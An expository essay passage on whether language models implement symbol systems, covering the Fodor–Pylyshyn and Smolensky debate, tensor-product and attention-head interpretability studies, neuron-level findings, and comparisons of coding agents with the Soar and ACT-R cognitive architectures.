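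Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that a network cannot have expandable memory, but a language model does have it, up to the limit of its context window, because its text can grow while its weights stay the same. They reasoned that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and so need a memory that can grow without changing the rest of the machine. A machine with a tape can be given more tape, but a network can store more only by adding units, which changes its connections and so makes it a different machine.

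The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from how pencil and paper help people reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that because paper helps people with difficult sentences, it suggests that their underlying ability is unlimited and that only memory or attention limits its use. Rumelhart and his colleagues think people depend on the paper to reason formally at all. Either explanation could apply to a language model that does better when it writes out its steps.

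### Implementation or approximation

Smolensky replied that the states of a network do have parts, but that the parts change with their context. For example, subtracting the pattern of activity for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it leaves features such as a brown liquid, a burnt smell and contact with porcelain. These features represent coffee only as it is in a cup, and the same subtraction with a can of coffee would give a different pattern, but the word "coffee" is the same in "cup of coffee" and "can of coffee". Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also objected that many connectionists were already working on structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

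Smolensky's more important reply was that a network can be systematic without implementing a classical system, because symbolic rules describe it only approximately. When a computer implements a program, the program describes exactly what the computer does at that level, and a programmer can ignore the circuits. Smolensky thought that symbolic rules are instead related to networks as Newtonian mechanics is related to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are very nearly right under ordinary conditions, and quantum mechanics explains why they work there and fail elsewhere.

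His example was a small network that answered questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistor increases. The network had many "soft" constraints, each of which the others could outweigh. It did not contain Ohm's law as a rule. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always reached the right answer, as if it were applying the laws of physics. Given contradictory information, it satisfied as many constraints as it could and broke Ohm's law if necessary.

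Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990, by which time he had also proposed tensor product representations, a mathematical method for combining the vectors of several parts into one. They objected that the parts of a classical expression are present whenever the whole is, as "John" is whenever someone writes "Susan loves John". The parts of Smolensky's vectors can be worked out mathematically but need not be physically present, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that is not present cannot cause anything. They also argued that a good theory should explain why systematic thought is the rule. Showing that a network can be systematic does not explain this, they said, because someone could equally well build one that is not.

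The demand to explain why thought is systematic is also a problem for the classical view. A programmer can write a classical program that accepts "Susan loves John" and rejects "John loves Susan", so a classical architecture makes systematic thought easy but doesn't guarantee it. The objection about missing parts is stronger, but it applies to vectors and not to written reasoning, where the parts are on the page.

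### What survives in a written chain of thought

The dispute looks different once the expressions are in the text and the network only has to read and extend them. Three claims about the text then need separate answers:

- The text has syntactic structure.
- That structure causes each new step.
- Each new step obeys exact rules.

All three are true of the machine with the tape, so they are easy to confuse with one another. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini describes how some could be true of a brain without the others. He argues that some of the brain's representations are structured like sentences, but that the brain processes them using "many other features" as well as their syntax. He also argues that these representations are not digital. A language model combines digital tokens with continuous processing, so it falls between his categories.

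The claim about syntactic structure is the easiest to accept. Every time the model writes the sentence "If A then B", the sentence contains "A" and "B". Fodor and McLaughlin argued that Smolensky's vectors lack this property.

One can test whether the structure causes the next step by reordering the words in a text. Modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", allows a model to conclude "B" from "If A then B. A." It allows no new conclusion from "If B then A. A.", which has the same words in a different order. A model that writes "B" after the first text, but says after the second that B does not follow, is responding to structure.

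The algebra experiments by Todd and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their networks could succeed only by using the relations among the tokens. But Zhu and colleagues found shortcuts in multiplication, which show that a model sometimes does not use what it has just written. So structure causes many of the steps in a written chain, but a reader cannot assume that it caused any particular step.

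The claim about exact rules does worst. Suppose that a model reliably follows modus ponens with letters, and then reads: "If Rex is a dog, then Rex has six legs. Rex is a dog. So the number of legs Rex has is". The form of the argument favors "six", and everything the model has learned about dogs favors "four". As a simplified illustration, suppose that the form adds *f* to the score of "six", that the content adds *c* to the score of "four", and that no other token is likely. The softmax function then gives

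P("six") = 1 / (1 + exp(*c* − *f*))

Let *f* be 4. With abstract letters, the content favors no rival answer, so *c* is 0 and the probability of the valid conclusion is 0.98. The probability falls to 0.73 when *c* is 3 and to 0.27 when *c* is 5. Under greedy decoding, the model would write "six" every time when *c* is 3 and "four" every time when *c* is 5. Someone who tested only the weaker conflict would see the model follow modus ponens every time, even though the rule is a soft constraint. Smolensky's circuit network also seemed to follow strict rules until it received contradictory information.

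Language models show this kind of influence. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave several models problems in which the logic either agreed or conflicted with everyday knowledge. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, whether syllogisms were valid, and which cards to turn over to test an "if... then" rule. Like people, they were generally more accurate when the content agreed with the logic. With syllogisms, for example, they tended to accept invalid arguments if the conclusions were believable.

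Those models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But a model that rarely breaks a rule still doesn't obey it exactly, and the difference matters in a long chain. If a model followed a rule at 99.9% of steps and its errors were independent, about half of its 700-step chains would contain an error.

A defender of the classical view can rightly say that an occasional error does not stop a computer from implementing a program. But a fault in a computer's memory is no more likely when a conclusion is hard to believe. If a model's errors depend on what the sentences mean, a description that mentions only their form cannot predict when they will occur. This is what Smolensky meant by approximation. The defender could still suggest that the network contains an exact rule-following mechanism, and that a separate mechanism based on familiar associations sometimes overrides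 it. Researchers cannot rule this out from the answers alone and would have to look for the two mechanisms in the activations.

Writing can also reduce the influence of content. A model can replace "Rex is a dog" with P and "Rex has six legs" with Q, apply modus ponens to the letters, and then translate the result back. This method fits the account of Rumelhart and his colleagues, since it turns a problem on which the network is unreliable into a series of patterns that it handles well. Content can still influence the translation back into words and, to a lesser degree, every other step. If exactness matters, the model can write the argument in a formal language and send it to a proof checker, an ordinary program that applies the rules regardless of what the letters stand for.

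## The view that the symbols are inside the activations

The views described so far place the symbols in the text and differ about the network that reads it. A third view is that the network builds structured symbols in its own activations, within a single forward pass and before it writes anything. If so, the written steps record part of a symbolic process that was already under way, and Smolensky's hypothesis that the processor works below the level of concepts needs some correction.

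For this to be true, a list of numbers has to be able to hold a structure as well as a mixture of ingredients.

### Tensor product representations

Researchers often describe a network's activations as sums of vectors, one for each concept present. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dog" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) in either order, so a network that only added vectors could not tell "the cat chases the dog" from "the dog chases the cat". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

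Smolensky's tensor product representations, which Fodor and McLaughlin criticized in 1990, are one solution. They treat a structure as a set of fillers (its elements), each paired with a role (the position it occupies). In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7 and the roles are numerator and denominator.

Roles have vectors too. Let the role of chaser be (1, 0) and the role of the animal chased be (1, 1). To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is a small grid, the tensor product of the two vectors, written with the sign ⊗. Adding the grids gives a representation of the whole event, here the cat chasing the dog:

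```
cat ⊗ chaser   +   dog ⊗ chased   =   whole event
    1  0               3  3               4  3
    2  0               1  1               3  1
```

If the dog chases the cat, the rows of the final grid are (4, 1) and (3, 2) instead. The grids for the two events differ only in the right column.

Unbinding recovers a filler from the grid. Each role has an unbinding vector, which gives 1 when multiplied by its own role vector and 0 when multiplied by the other one. The chaser's unbinding vector is (1, −1). Applying it to the rows of the first grid gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the filler is (1, 2), the cat. The unbinding vector for the animal chased is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1), the dog. Unbinding is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and it can still work well otherwise.

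No number in the grid belongs to the cat alone, which is why Fodor and McLaughlin denied that such parts could cause anything.

### Replacing a network's encodings with an equation

Smolensky proposed these representations as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) whether ordinary networks learn them without being designed to.

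Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about which fillers and roles a network uses. They then fit an equation to the vectors that the network produces:

*E* = *W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's coordinates. The final step is to replace the network's vectors with the equation's and count how often the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

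They first tried this on small networks that reverse lists of letters, turning "Q M Z" into "Z M Q". With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, at least 99.98% of the answers were right in each of the ten copies of the network. Counting positions only from the left worked poorly, and so did treating the list as an unordered collection. These failures show that the equation cannot fit just anything. Adding roles did not always help either, since a scheme with 729 roles did worse than the two-ended one, which has 21. The unordered scheme worked well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant.

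The researchers then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They took each model's vector for the period at the end of a list or sentence and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this network always reconstructed the words correctly, whether it was given the model's vectors or the equation's.

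For more complex sentences, it did better with the equation's vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, for example, accuracy was 96% with the equation's vectors and 71% with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues argue that this is because the model's vectors have this structure only approximately, and the equation supplies a cleaner version. The structure was also simpler than a grammatical analysis, because roles based on word order fitted the complex sentences better than roles based on syntax.

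These tests leave open whether the language models themselves use the structure, since the network that read the vectors was a new one. The researchers therefore ran GPT-OSS on tasks from four domains:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms
- computer code, where the model had to predict the output of short Python programs
- language, where it had to make sentences passive, change their tense or turn them into questions

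They replaced the vectors for each problem's tokens at every layer, leaving only the fixed instructions unchanged, and GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the replacements. With the best roles, average accuracy on each task was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal score, which ranged from 76% on syllogisms to over 96% on most other tasks. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of *x*". Each token's vector also had to contain information about the earlier tokens.

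### Editing one part of a structure

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should change one fact without changing the others. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, and on average the model's answer matched the edited input 90.3% of the time. For example, replacing the 3 with an 8 in the model's representation of −2 + 3 × −4 should change its answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time.

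Other edits kept a word but moved it to a different role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the model was asked to change a sentence's tense, these edits worked for 98.0% of adjectives, 95.8% of relative clauses and 89.2% of prepositional phrases. Changing only the vectors at the moved words was much less effective, so the model seems to spread information about structure across many tokens.

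This is a good reply to Fodor and McLaughlin. The edit changes every number in a vector, so "polite" has no separate location in it, but removing "polite" from one role and adding it to another has the same effect as moving the word would.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network stores each combination separately, with one entry for "scientist as subject" and an unrelated entry for "scientist as object". That would be the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized, with a node for each thought. They left some combinations out when fitting the equation and then used it on inputs that contained them. If the network stored combinations separately, the equation would place the unfamiliar words correctly only by chance, which is one time in six for three words. It did much better than chance for all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, which was also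 the task where the equation lost the most accuracy.

The networks' own training did not exclude these combinations, so the result concerns how they store familiar material and does not show that they can handle new combinations. In earlier experiments that McCoy and colleagues discuss, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

### Variables in attention heads

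DISCOVER describes what a network stores, but not how the network builds or uses it. In 2024, Smolensky and other colleagues showed in theory that an algorithm based on tensor products could explain how language models learn a task from examples in a prompt. Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for a symbolic mechanism in a real model, Llama3-70B, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

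The prompts gave two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "moon cup moon, tree pen tree, road fish". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "road". If the pattern were ABB, as it was in other prompts, the answer would be "fish". The words were random, so associations between them could not help, but the model was right 95% of the time.

The researchers traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, which are parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another:

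1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within each example and represent each word by its part in the pattern, A or B.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the sequence of As and Bs to predict which variable comes next.
3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished example.

To test the first step, the researchers compared examples such as "moon cup moon" and "cup moon moon". Both end in "moon", but it is A in the first and B in the second. Copying the early heads' output from one prompt into the other pushed the model toward the answer that fit the source prompt's pattern. When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only once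 almost all the heads in those layers were off.

This is the best evidence that symbols need not begin in the text, because A and B appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the variables were not fully abstract, since the heads' outputs also carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the content of an argument affects how well models judge its logic.

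A network can also solve the task without such variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on these patterns and then swapped the internal representations of A and B. If a network uses the variables, its answer should change to the one the other pattern requires. In networks trained with 100 different tokens and two patterns, only 5% of answers changed, even though the networks had reached 95% accuracy. With ten patterns, 95% changed. Much longer training also led the networks trained with few tokens to develop variables.

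More varied training made shortcuts less useful. The network's design mattered less than this variety, and with 10,000 tokens even a network without attention heads developed the variables. However, Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three steps found in Llama3-70B, and they applied the pattern to new words differently.

### What single neurons respond to

A network's smallest units are its neurons, and each produces one number. Smolensky expected each concept to involve many units and each unit to be involved in many concepts. Early research on language models seemed to confirm this. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for people to study, because many respond to unrelated things. Its standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

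In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that about 90% of the cases in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Jobs that seem unrelated often grew out of each other. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations are given.

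Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model, for instance, is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

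*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports Cammarata's claim but also shows its limits. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the specialist parts of a Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons also made it possible to tell passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. But some neurons had several unrelated functions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so being able to read individual neurons does not make what the model does simple to explain.

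These findings count against the claim that the units all lie below the level of concepts, since a neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic is at the level of concepts. Smolensky's claim that concepts involve many units has more support, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The evidence is also consistent with his claim that no conceptual description is complete and precise. When Tigges and colleagues simulated a neuron from its description, they made up for only 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

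Like Fodor and Pylyshyn's node labeled "A & B", a Titanic neuron has no syntax. McCoy and colleagues found structure in the larger vectors that neurons help build. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to a token's running representation. Single neurons can therefore have simple functions while roles and fillers are spread across the whole vector.

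### Symbols in the problem or in the process

A network that behaves as if it used symbols may only be solving a problem that people describe with symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues take roughly this position. McCoy and Webb, who worked on the experiments above, are co-authors.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that the main evidence for symbols in the human mind was people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Neural networks now do these things too. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. So these abilities are no longer good evidence that a mind uses symbols.

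They still give symbols a role, using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes how the system solves it. Language, logic and code are symbolic systems, and networks learn from data that such systems produced, so symbols belong in the description of the problem even though the network solves it through subsymbolic processes.

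For example, Li and Webb's networks with few tokens and two patterns solved a symbolic problem, but exchanging A and B inside them had almost no effect. By contrast, changing a variable or role inside Llama3-70B or GPT-OSS changes the model's answers in the way a symbolic account predicts. So on these tasks, symbols describe part of the models' method as well as the problem. This result fits Griffiths and colleagues' expectation that the truth lies somewhere between networks that implement symbol systems and networks that do without them.

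A close fit between a network and an equation is weaker evidence than these edits, because the researchers chose the roles in advance and a rich set of roles can imitate a simpler one. For example, roles based on positions counted from both ends would fit a network that counted only from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept that their method therefore cannot identify exactly which roles a network uses.

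Successful edits can also mislead, because a vector can control a model without standing for any one concept in it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and two vectors that each worked for one task but pushed the model toward an unrelated one when added together. This is less of a problem for DISCOVER, because McCoy and colleagues fitted their vectors to copy the model's representations, not to change its answers. But they tested only tasks that a short conventional program could solve perfectly, and ordinary writing is much less regular.

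McCoy and colleagues side with Smolensky's older position that networks only approximate symbol systems. As evidence, they cite the edits that failed and the noisy vectors for periods. This position is weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical view, but it still puts structured symbols inside the forward pass.

### Whether the network interprets its internal symbols

Newell and Simon required designation and interpretation as well as structure. The internal variables probably meet their definition of designation, since the retrieval heads use a variable to find the word it stands for. Interpretation is harder to show, because the expression would have to designate a process that the network then carries out. No one appears to have tested this directly, but two of the experiments come close.

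Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", which represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. To identify function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer show the task, then insert a head's usual output. If the right answer becomes more likely again, the inserted vector has in effect specified which operation the rest of the network should perform.

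In the other case, the Python task, each program defined two functions, such as one that reversed a list and one that added a letter to it, and then called one of them. When McCoy and colleagues edited the internal representation of which function the program called, GPT-OSS gave the other function's output 95% of the time, so an expression in the activations had determined which process the model carried out.

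In both cases, though, the internal expression selects a process the prompt already defined or illustrated. A physical symbol system can also write a new procedure, store it, revise it and run it later. A forward pass is poorly suited to this because it goes through each layer only once, and later passes can read the vectors stored for earlier tokens but cannot change them. But the model can write a new procedure into its text and follow it over many passes.

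## The view that the symbol system is the whole agent program, compared with Soar and ACT-R

An agent can save a new procedure to a file, correct a line of it later and run it again after the text in which the model first wrote it is gone. In Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, a language model writes small programs for tasks in the game. Ordinary software runs these programs and stores the working ones in a library, and Voyager loads them again when a new task needs them.

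On a fourth view, the model, its files, its tools and its scaffold form a single symbol system. In a 2023 essay on scaffolded models as natural-language computers, Beren Millidge compared the model to a computer's processor, the context window to working memory and an external store of text to a disk.

Files and tools supply most of what the text alone lacked under Newell and Simon's five further requirements. An agent can even write a script, which is a new expression for a new process, and have a computer run it exactly.

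A program can meet the definition of a symbol system fairly easily, so comparing an agent with Soar and the related ACT-R is more informative. Newell also helped build Soar, which was meant to show how a symbol system could produce general intelligence.

### Production rules and text completion

Soar and ACT-R both run on production rules. A production rule pairs a condition with an action that the system may carry out whenever the condition holds. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the logician Emil Post, who in 1943 described logical systems as rules for turning one string of symbols into another. The rule XYZ → XWZ, for example, replaces Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z.

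By themselves, the rules determine only which strings are reachable from a starting string. To get an algorithm, one also has to decide which rule takes priority. Sumers and colleagues give an example that divides a number by five, with the number written as strokes. Its rules, from highest priority to lowest, amount to this:

1. Replace `*|||||` with `|*`.
2. If the string contains `*`, stop.
3. Put `*` at the front of the string.

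Given eleven strokes, the system applies the third rule once and the first rule twice, and then the second rule ends the run:

```
|||||||||||
*|||||||||||
|*||||||
||*|
```

The strokes before the star give the answer, two, and the stroke after it gives the remainder, one.

By 1972 Newell and Simon were using rules whose conditions referred to goals and to the state of the world. One of their examples was a thermostat that turns on the furnace if the furnace is off and the temperature is below 70 degrees. Later researchers connected large sets of such rules to sensors, memories and a fixed procedure for choosing what to do next, and called the result a cognitive architecture.

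Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model resembles a production system. If X is the prompt and Y is a continuation, completing the text is the production X → XY. The model gives each continuation a probability, P(Y | X), and sampling selects which production to apply. Prompting methods are then short sequences of productions. In self-critique, for instance, the text goes from a question Q to QA when the model adds an answer, to QAC when it adds a criticism, and to QACA when it answers again.

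This is a fair description of how the text changes, but it leaves out what produces the changes. The condition of a production rule either holds or fails, and a programmer can delete one rule without changing the others. A language model has no such list of rules, since the same weights produce every continuation. A simple table of how often one word follows another also gives probabilities for continuations, so it would count as a probabilistic production system too. The analogy is therefore weak evidence that a language model works by symbols.

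This view is more useful as advice to engineers. Production systems needed memory and control before they could act as agents, and language models need them for much the same reasons. Sumers and colleagues therefore give their ideal agent features taken mostly from Soar: a working memory, long-term memories for facts, experiences and skills, and a cycle in which it proposes, evaluates and selects actions.

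### A failed file edit in Soar

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom built the first version of Soar in the early 1980s, and researchers have since used it in robots, computer games and large military simulations. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that Soar's rules contribute knowledge about operators rather than compete to act. Operators are units of action such as adding two numbers, turning a robot or sending a command to other software.

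Suppose a Soar program has to change a timeout from 30 to 60 in a settings file. Its editing tool replaces a line only if the program supplies the old line exactly. The program's version of the line begins with four spaces, but the line in the file begins with a tab.

1. **Propose.** Rules compare their conditions with working memory, which holds the goal and the known facts. One of them proposes the operator "edit-file".
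2. **Select.** Other rules can add preferences, such as that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject one. A fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to choose a single operator, here "edit-file".
3. **Apply.** A rule for the selected operator sends the edit command to the tool.

The tool returns "no match", and this result enters working memory at the start of the next cycle. If no rule covers the result, "edit-file" stays selected and nothing changes. Soar treats this as an impasse. An impasse also occurs if no rule proposes an operator, or if rules propose several and the preferences do not determine which to select.

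At an impasse, Soar creates a substate, a new workspace linked to the original one. The same cycle runs in the substate to resolve the impasse. In this case, rules in the substate might propose reading the file, then comparing its lines with the one the program tried to replace. If a line differs only in its spacing, the rules send a second edit command with the correct line. Soar then discards the substate.

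A process called chunking turns the solution into new rules. Whenever a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and identifies which facts from the original state they tested. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In this example, one new rule would be roughly "If the selected operator is edit-file, and the tool has returned 'no match', read the file." The next time the same situation arises, this rule fires immediately and there is no impasse.

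However, someone first had to write the rules that Soar used in the substate. Without them, Soar would reach another impasse inside the first.

### The same edit in a coding agent

When an edit fails in a current coding agent, the scaffold adds the error message to the text the model reads. The model might then write that the spacing probably differs, call a tool to read the file, copy the line exactly and try again. Nobody had to write a rule about spacing, because the model's training text contained many such errors and their fixes.

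But the agent has no equivalent of Soar's impasse detection. The software can always draw another token, even when many are almost equally likely, so a model that lacks the knowledge it needs will still write something. The agent stops to reconsider only if the model writes that it is stuck or the scaffold has a separate check, such as a limit on repeated errors.

The failed attempt also stays in the text. Some scaffolds avoid this by giving a subproblem to a second run of the model, which has its own context window, and adding only its final report to the original text. This is much like a Soar substate, except that a substate has access to everything in the state above it, while the second run has only the information that the first run passed to it.

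A session doesn't change the model's weights. The agent may repeat a mistake in the next session unless it saved a note, such as "the settings file uses tabs", and the scaffold puts that note into the new prompt.

### ACT-R's numbers

Soar's designers mainly wanted to build capable agents. ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, is mainly for modeling people, including how long they take and what they forget. In Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, the architecture consists of modules for functions such as perception, movement, goals and memory. Each module places a chunk in a buffer, where production rules can respond to it. (In ACT-R a chunk is a small bundle of facts, not a learned rule.)

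In ACT-R, only one production fires at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. If several match the contents of its buffers, ACT-R favors the one with the highest utility, a number that rises or falls with the rewards that followed the production's earlier uses.

Facts in long-term memory have numbers too. A fact's base-level activation is

*B* = ln(Σⱼ *t*ⱼ^−0.5)

where *t*ⱼ is the time in seconds since the *j*th use of the fact. For a fact used 10 and 100 seconds ago, the two terms are 10^−0.5 = 0.316 and 100^−0.5 = 0.1. They add up to 0.416, and the natural logarithm of that is about −0.88. If another 90 seconds pass without the fact being used, the times become 100 and 190 seconds, and the activation falls to about −1.76.

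The equation reflects how likely a person is to need a memory again, given how recently and how often they have used it. If the activation is read literally as the logarithm of the odds, −0.88 means odds of 0.42 to 1, or a probability of about 29%. The current context can add to the activation. In both ACT-R and Soar, activation spreads between linked items, so thinking about a river makes the riverbank sense of "bank" easier to retrieve. Higher activation makes retrieval faster and more likely, and a fact with too little activation is not retrieved.

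ACT-R combined a symbolic level with a numerical one long before language models did. A language model's use of continuous numbers is no reason to deny that it is part of a symbol system, because the same argument would also rule out ACT-R.

The numbers in ACT-R and Soar play a different role from those in a language model, however. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, calls activations and utilities "metadata", or data about the symbols. He avoids the more common term "subsymbolic" because it can also refer to the machinery that implements symbols. In ACT-R, the activation of "3 + 4 = 7" usually affects whether and when the fact is retrieved but not its content, although one kind of retrieval averages the values of several matching facts. A language model's activations are part of the machinery that implements symbols, so changing them can change the 7 to another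 number.

### Five mechanisms compared

| | Soar | ACT-R | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A graph of linked facts with no fixed limit | A fixed set of buffers, each holding one chunk | The context window, plus variables that the scaffold keeps |
| Long-term memory | Rules, general facts and a record of past episodes | Productions and facts | The weights, files, saved logs and the scaffold's code |
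| Choice between actions | Preferences, with learned numbers where these do not decide | Match to the buffers, combined with utility | Token probabilities, sometimes with checks by the scaffold |
| Response to being stuck | An impasse creates a substate | A buffer reports a failed retrieval, and productions can respond | An error message joins the text |
| Learning from a solved problem | Chunking makes a new rule | Production compilation merges two rules that fired in succession | Saved notes or scripts; the weights change only with further training |

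The three systems are most alike in how they divide memory. Soar's working memory has no fixed limit, but comparing its contents with the rules takes more computation as it grows, so Soar stores most facts elsewhere and retrieves them with a cue. A coding agent has the same reason to keep most of a project in files and read only what it needs. In each case, the system can act without a fact it has stored because it didn't retrieve it.

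The systems differ most in how they learn. Soar takes a learned rule's conditions from a record of what the successful reasoning used. A note in an agent's memory file is a sentence written by a person or model that may have drawn the wrong lesson. For example, "always read the file before editing" would prevent the tab error but waste time elsewhere, and "use tabs" would cause errors in the next project. However, a note can record any kind of lesson, including one about a user's wishes, after a single experience.

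Soar's method, chunking, would be hard to add directly to a language model. Chunking requires the decisions in a substate to be deterministic, so that the same conditions always lead to the same result. Soar does not use it when numeric preferences made the choice. A language model's reasoning usually involves random sampling. Greedy decoding would remove the randomness but would not show which earlier tokens a step depended on.

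### What has carried over

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (July 2026) made a more systematic comparison, covering ten older architectures, eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 more specialized systems. They required more than shared words such as "memory" and "reflection" for a match. For instance, a saved checkpoint counts as a counterpart to Soar's substate only if a particular kind of failure creates it and its scope is limited. They graded each match from 0, for a similar idea, to 4, for a mechanism that changes its own future behavior in response to results.

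Many parts of the older designs have modern counterparts. Several memory systems reached grade 4 because they learn from results what to store, retrieve or discard. But none of them uses a single set of numbers, as ACT-R does, to connect how available a memory is, how long it takes to retrieve and how useful the resulting action will be.

Language model agents reproduce only parts of Soar's response to failure. PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up a recovery for each type. Shepherd can return to an earlier point in an agent's run and try a different branch. Reflexion changes an agent's later attempts after one fails. Fan and Lan found no system that combines these into Soar's sequence, in which a specific failure opens a protected workspace, the workspace returns a result, and the system learns a rule whose conditions are the ones that mattered to the result.

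GraSP chooses among learned skills according to their past success, checks each step, makes limited repairs and returns to general planning if the repairs fail. The review had been expected to find no system that did all of this.

These grades are provisional, since one person assigned them, and each is for the best example found, not for typical agents. Fan and Lan's explanation for the gaps matters more here. In the older architectures, the program fixes what an operator or an impasse does. Language agents often store plans and lessons as ordinary sentences, whose meaning depends on how the model processes them in a later call. In Newell's terms, the expression is there, but the process that gives it a designation varies. Fan and Lan add that stored text may lack authority over what the agent does, since an agent can have a field labeled "goal" in its memory although nothing forces its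 later actions to follow it.

They also found that most of the similarities arose without engineers copying the older systems. Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird argued in 2025 that such convergence was common even before language models, with different research groups repeatedly arriving at the same "cognitive design patterns". Wray and his colleagues used the patterns that language agents still lack to predict what researchers would work on next. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends deliberate copying, on the grounds that cognitive science and AI have already found methods that suit many kinds of problem.

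Language model agents have converged on a design similar to Soar's, but this is only weak evidence that they are symbol systems like Soar. Any agent that pursues a goal over many steps has to keep track of its situation, choose actions and recover from mistakes, whatever it is made of. The similarity shows that Soar's designers identified these needs well.

### Hybrids

Cognitive architectures lost popularity partly because people had to write so many rules by hand. Language models can write rules, which makes it attractive to combine them with these architectures. In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues go further and suggest training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a Soar agent's own experience as it happens. The network would serve as one of the agent's memories.

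The clearest experimental result is from *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to write Soar rules for water-jug problems, such as measuring out one liter with a five-liter jug and a three-liter jug. One model call turns a description of the problem into rules, which Soar runs immediately. A second call uses the record of the run to suggest improvements, and the best rules go into a library of examples for the next attempt. More than 86% of attempts produced working rules. On average, the rules took 1.98 times the minimum possible number of decision cycles to solve the problems, about a thousandth of what the baseline methods needed. With this feedback, some smaller models did better than larger ones.

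The task was easy for this method because water jugs are a standard example in Soar's teaching material, and the library supplied the models with rules from that material. The result shows that a model can write and improve exact rules when Soar tests them, but it doesn't show that a model can do this for a problem nobody has formalized.

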